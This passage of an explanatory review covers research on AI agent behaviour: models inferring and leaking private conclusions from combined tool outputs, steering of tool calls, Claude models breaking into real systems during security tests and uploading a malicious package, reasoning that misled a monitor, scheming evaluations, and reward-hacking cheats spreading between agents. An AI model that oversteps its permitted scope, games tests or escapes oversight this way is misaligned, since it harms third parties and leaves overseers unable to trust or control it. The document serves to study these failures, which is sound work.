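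In a harder version of the problem, no single source contains the private fact. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, describe an agent preparing an employee's expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch with Jason M., the contact list describes him as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The agent infers that the employee may be looking for another job and mentions this in the report, which goes to their manager.

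Qiao and colleagues define such cases by three conditions:

- the conclusion is sensitive;
- no single tool's reply supports it;
- some combination of at least two replies does.

They wrote 1,000 cases in which a harmless request requires two to five tools. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, but disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Nobody had attacked the agents or tampered with their tools. With reasoning turned on, four of the models still disclosed it 81.4% of the time. These figures don't estimate how often such disclosures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every case to make one possible.

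An auditor could anticipate some of these disclosures without studying the model, by listing what each tool can return and who will see the result. But an agent with 20 tools has 21,679 combinations of two to five tools, and whether a combination reveals something depends on what the files contain that day.

### How a model decides to call a tool

Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside a model at a single tool call. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that changing one verb in a programming request could determine whether a model called a tool or answered in text. For example, Qwen3-8B would call a tool when asked to "write" a function, but not when asked to "discuss" it.

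Averaging the difference in activity between such pairs of prompts gave a tool-call vector. Adding it at layer 24 made the model start a call on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" prompt. The same vector, rescaled, fully controlled whether the model started web searches, database queries and emails.

The vector controlled tool calls less reliably in long runs. Gong and colleagues tested it in telecom conversations with 16 to 43 tools and contexts of up to 15,690 tokens. Subtracting the vector stopped only 36.7% of the calls, and adding it started a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Someone who had tested only short prompts would have expected nearly 100% in both cases.

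The model's tendency to call tools also depends heavily on text the developer writes. When the prompt included only the template showing how to format a call, the model almost always called a tool, even when asked to discuss something, and without the template it almost never did. The full prompt strongly inclined the model to call tools, and verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed this inclination. The same model could therefore be much more likely to call tools in one company's product than in another's.

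In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model chooses. They averaged the model's activity over two or three requests for each tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages as a steering vector. In eight models choosing among 15 tools, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56–78% of pairs. It never worked for near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message", where the choice could determine who receives a private summary.

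Wu and colleagues steered models only on single requests, but they tried a related intervention on 20 multi-step airline tasks. They replaced each tool the model chose with the one whose average activity was closest to the model's current activity. This changed the share of tasks completed by −30 to +5 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing tools with a measurement that identifies the right one fairly well in single requests can therefore worsen performance on long tasks.

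A model can also represent a tool as necessary and still not call it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared the direction that represents whether a tool is necessary with the one that represents making the call. In two Qwen3 models, the directions were partly aligned in the middle of the network but nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token, where the model determines its next output. An auditor who found both parts could wrongly assume that the first leads to the second.

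Bad tool calls are easier to detect than to explain. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on neurons in six models. The detectors identified unnecessary and missing calls with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 1.00 before the model wrote anything, and calls with wrong arguments with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 before the calls ran. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of up to 86.4% for a similar detector. But detectors that Ke and colleagues built from equally large random sets of neurons worked almost as well. The information is evidently spread widely through the network, so a neuron's usefulness to a detector is poor evidence that it causes the error.

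Ke and colleagues then steered the models only when a detector predicted a mistake. Unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. This improvement is useful, but it would not have helped Dana. The agent chose the right tools and arguments at every step, so even a perfect detector of these errors would have flagged nothing.

### Web agents that act on elements that do not exist

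Agents often act on false assumptions about their environment. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved the task. Agents can evidently recover from some of these errors, so a forecast that assumes every hallucinated call makes the run fail would predict too many failures.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to explain such an error from the model's internals. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, giving it a list of the available actions at each step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car retailer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not listed. It seemed to choose a plausible strategy, such as searching, and then act as if the page supported it.

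A probe could predict these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote its first token. Steering the model along a similar probe's direction as it began to name the page element corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At these rates, steering would reduce the number of invalid actions per 1,000 from 326 to about 96. However, this estimate covers only single steps, and each corrected action changes which page comes next.

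The researchers had much less success in finding the components responsible. Their best intervention on attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Amplifying single MLPs could make the model produce invalid actions, but these were nonsense strings, unlike the plausible but nonexistent search boxes it produced without intervention. They also found no features clearly related to the error in a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text.

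Some of these difficulties come from the loop. Activation patching needs closely matched prompts, but a valid and an invalid action usually come from different pages with different histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list. This produced an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged too much to compare.

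The source of the model's information also changed during a run. Scrambling the list of actions affected the model's choice when the chosen element appeared nowhere else. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element and could recover its name from its own history. The list and the history act like two inputs to an OR gate, but the history input exists only because of what the agent did earlier, so a circuit found at the first step would not include it.

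Even the successful steering depended on details of the agent's design. Both the probe and the steering worked much worse when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list. A developer who made this small change would have to test the probe again.

### Break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Each model had to find secret information in a fictional company's network. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

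Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into a neighbouring system after the test environment shut down the model's target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It eventually broke into a third party's machine.

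At least four parts contributed. Anthropic later tested two of them, persistence and belief about the setting, by replaying stretches of the runs with altered text:

| Part | What Anthropic knew beforehand | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Measuring it was the purpose of the tests | The break-ins required it |
| Persistence | Earlier models had shown milder recklessness | When allowed to end an impossible task without penalty, the research model did so every time, within four turns of losing its target |
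| Belief about the setting | Earlier models had shown milder biased reasoning | A plain statement that a host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route to upload the package |
| Open connection | Nothing; the prompts ruled it out | Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents |

Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each tool reply from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the run, when the context was full of the model's own earlier claims that everything was simulated, it clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. A test on isolated replies would therefore have given a false impression of how the model would behave.

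Persistence also grew out of the loop. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then replayed the run:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped (%) |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90 |
| One turn earlier | 55 |
| Two turns earlier | 45 |
| Three turns earlier | 40 |
| No reminder | 0 |

Mythos 5 nearly always obeyed the reminder when tested with a single request, but after three more turns of its own activity, it usually carried on despite it. The single-request test would therefore not have predicted the later behaviour. The run in question lasted almost 1,900 actions.

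Not all the parts were necessary, so a forecast that required both a false belief in a simulation and a configuration error would have missed two cases. In the first, Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack it. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it contacted the system from about 69% to 23%. In the second, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

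With hindsight, Anthropic knew enough about the parts to raise the possibility that a skilled and reckless model would do damage if it reached the internet, but not enough to predict which models would do so or how often. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

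No test before release had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulated test of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic got these figures by recreating the composite after seeing it, not by combining measurements of the parts. The figures may also be poor estimates for real settings, because the models that did harm described some or all of the situation as fake, which was correct in this test.

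Explaining the incidents afterwards was difficult too. In July, Anthropic's first report covered three of them. Anthropic described these as closer to operational failures and largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness were also involved. Evidence from the models' internal activity played a small part in this change. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them Anthropic's tools translated some of its internal activity as a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts.

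### The argument from missing abilities

Predicting what a model cannot do may be easier than predicting what it will do. If a harmful behaviour requires an ability that a model lacks, the model can't carry it out. This argument doesn't depend on how the parts would interact, so it avoids most of the problems with predicting composite behaviours.

Phuong and colleagues applied it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They were concerned about scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer doesn't share. They designed five tests of stealth, a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and 11 of situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the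 frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

A missing ability rules out a harm only if every route to the harm requires that ability. In the break-in runs, for example, Anthropic found no hidden goals and no attempts to conceal what the models had done, so evidence that a model cannot scheme would not have ruled out the break-ins. Mythos 5's failure to act on the signs that it was on the real internet may have contributed to the harm. Poor situational awareness can make a model worse at scheming but more likely to damage a real system that it mistakes for a fake one.

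It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability. A model may fail a test because of the prompt or its context, and succeed when these change. If researchers had judged Mythos 5 only by its reasoning during the incident, they might have concluded that it could not tell a real system from a simulated one, but its copies usually could. An agent that does lack an ability can still get it by using a tool or copying another agent's work.

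The argument no longer holds once models acquire the ability. The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring than Phuong and colleagues' 2025 results, though it doesn't come from their own tests. Mythos 5 could usually recognise evidence of a real system in isolation, and it sometimes suspected a test without saying so. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI incident when it saw the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. Nothing indicates that the model was trying to fool the monitor, so this isn't proof of stealth, but it shows that oversight can fail even if the model has no plan to evade it.

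Once a model has all the necessary abilities, the argument can't be used to predict how likely the harmful behaviour is. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions much less often in the simulated test. To estimate the likelihood, a developer would need evidence about the model's inclinations and the safeguards around it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents share their work, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effects of this sharing in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. They could instead submit correct code that failed it, or report the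 problem.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If each agent in a team of 16 independently had a 7% chance of cheating, about one would cheat on average. If the other 15 then saw that cheat marked as accepted and 94% of them copied it, about 14 more would cheat in the next round. Testing single agents with an empty record would measure the 7% rate but not the copying.

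Some agents cheated without having seen a bad example. When the instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, four of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. As with the template that made Qwen3-8B call tools, a short piece of text from outside the model had a large effect on its behaviour.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed acceptance.

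Vaid suggests that the record may give agents both permission to cheat and a working method. In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a probe measured how strongly the model represented cheating as permitted, on a scale where 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is allowed. The average was 0.49 for agents that saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 for those that saw the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but both averages are well above zero, so seeing the example seems to have been enough to make the model represent cheating as more permitted. Such internal evidence is unusual. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on the safety of groups of agents mostly studies behaviour without identifying the mechanisms that cause it.

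Cheating did not spread in every setting. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of agents without one. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for agent teams in general. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer is a poor basis for predicting whether it will copy cheats.

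In many of these experiments, Vaid gave an agent a prepared record instead of running a whole team. A developer could do the same before deploying a team and use the agent's responses to estimate how a cheat would spread. This would predict the team's behaviour from its parts, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the developer had thought to put in the record.
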